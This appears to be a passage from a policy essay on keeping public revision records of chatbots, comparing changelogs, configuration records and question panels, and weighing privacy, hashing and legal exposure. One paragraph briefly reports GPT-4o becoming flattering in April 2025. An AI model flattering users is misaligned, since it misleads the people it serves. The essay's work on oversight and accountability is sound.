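A saved answer can harm someone long after the chatbot has stopped giving it. If a chatbot falsely accuses a teacher of a crime and the company fixes the error, a public archive of answers could keep the accusation online and easy to find. Whoever runs the archive can reduce this risk by leaving private people out of the questions it tracks, or by reporting only that false accusations fell from, say, 12 answers in 100 to none.

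Deleting a text doesn't have to break a tamper-evident log. The log needs to contain only a hash of each text, so the keeper can store the text separately and delete it later. If the text is short, someone could guess the words and confirm the guess by calculating the hash. To prevent that, the keeper can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, then delete the number along with the text. With these precautions, the risk is small for a panel of chosen questions but larger for an archive of varied conversations, because nobody can read every answer before it goes online.

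Legal exposure is harder to deal with. If a company recorded that it had corrected wrong voting deadlines on October 20, the entry would help a voter who missed an October 15 deadline sue the company. Its lawyers might advise it to write "improved election responses" instead, or to look less hard for errors. If that happened often, the record would contain less information than the companies' voluntary accounts do now.

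*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that scientists hide mistakes partly because they have no routine way to correct a published paper. They can add a brief correction, which later readers may miss, or withdraw the paper. Because even an ordinary error can be catastrophic, they learn to make their work look cleaner than it was. The same reasoning suggests that if chatbot companies published corrections every week, each one would attract less attention. This is a good argument about reputations but a weaker one about lawsuits, since a plaintiff needs only one damaging entry.

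Corrections in scientific journals can also conceal what changed. *Academ-AI* (2024) lists articles that contained the phrase "Regenerate response", a button label that authors had apparently copied from ChatGPT along with its text. The phrase later disappeared from several articles without a formal correction. One revised article came with a statement that its "minor changes" did not affect the academic content, without identifying those changes. Another gained a statement that the author had used AI only for proofreading, but this was later removed too.

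Fixed fields would leave less room for vague entries. A company that has to give the date, the component, and the old and new text or hash can't replace them with "minor changes". Legislators could also specify that an entry is not by itself an admission of fault. Even so, companies would probably keep their reasons brief and bland. This drawback is among the hardest to avoid, but it mainly affects the explanation of a change rather than the evidence that it happened.

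### Comparing three options

A full revision history would combine several kinds of record, but companies and outsiders could start with any one of them:

| Option | Who would gain most | Main costs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller changelogs | Ordinary users and developers | Staff time; legal exposure | Changes the company considers minor or doesn't know about |
| Public configuration record | Researchers, auditors and regulators | Logging software; protecting security details and trade secrets | How the answers changed |
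| Public question panel | Journalists, voters and anyone concerned about particular answers | Continuing fees and staff time; false alarms; political pressure | Causes, small changes and answers to other questions |

These kinds of records would have performed quite differently in past incidents. A handwritten changelog would probably have left out the unapproved line in Grok's prompt in February 2025, but an automatic configuration record would have included it. When GPT-4o became flattering in late April 2025, a configuration record would have shown new weights, and a panel of test questions would have revealed the flattery only if it included questions likely to elicit it. For the wrong voting deadlines of October 2026, a configuration record might have shown nothing, while a panel with questions about deadlines could have caught the errors before the election.

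Fuller changelogs are the easiest to justify, since OpenAI already writes exact entries about other kinds of change. A configuration record would take more work, but it offers the most to people whose job is to check these systems. Companies could delay publishing sensitive entries or publish only hashes of them. For the largest chatbots, the benefit of a configuration record probably outweighs the drawbacks.

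The case for a panel depends on its size. Fifty questions on subjects such as voting, medicine and public office would be cheap enough to run on several chat apps, and people could check every reported change by hand. A panel of thousands would find more changes, but it would also produce more false alarms than a small staff could investigate, and there is little evidence yet that enough people would use the results. A small panel is also the most urgent of the three to start, because outsiders can no longer collect a version's answers once the company has replaced it. A company can still write a better changelog entry months later from its internal records.
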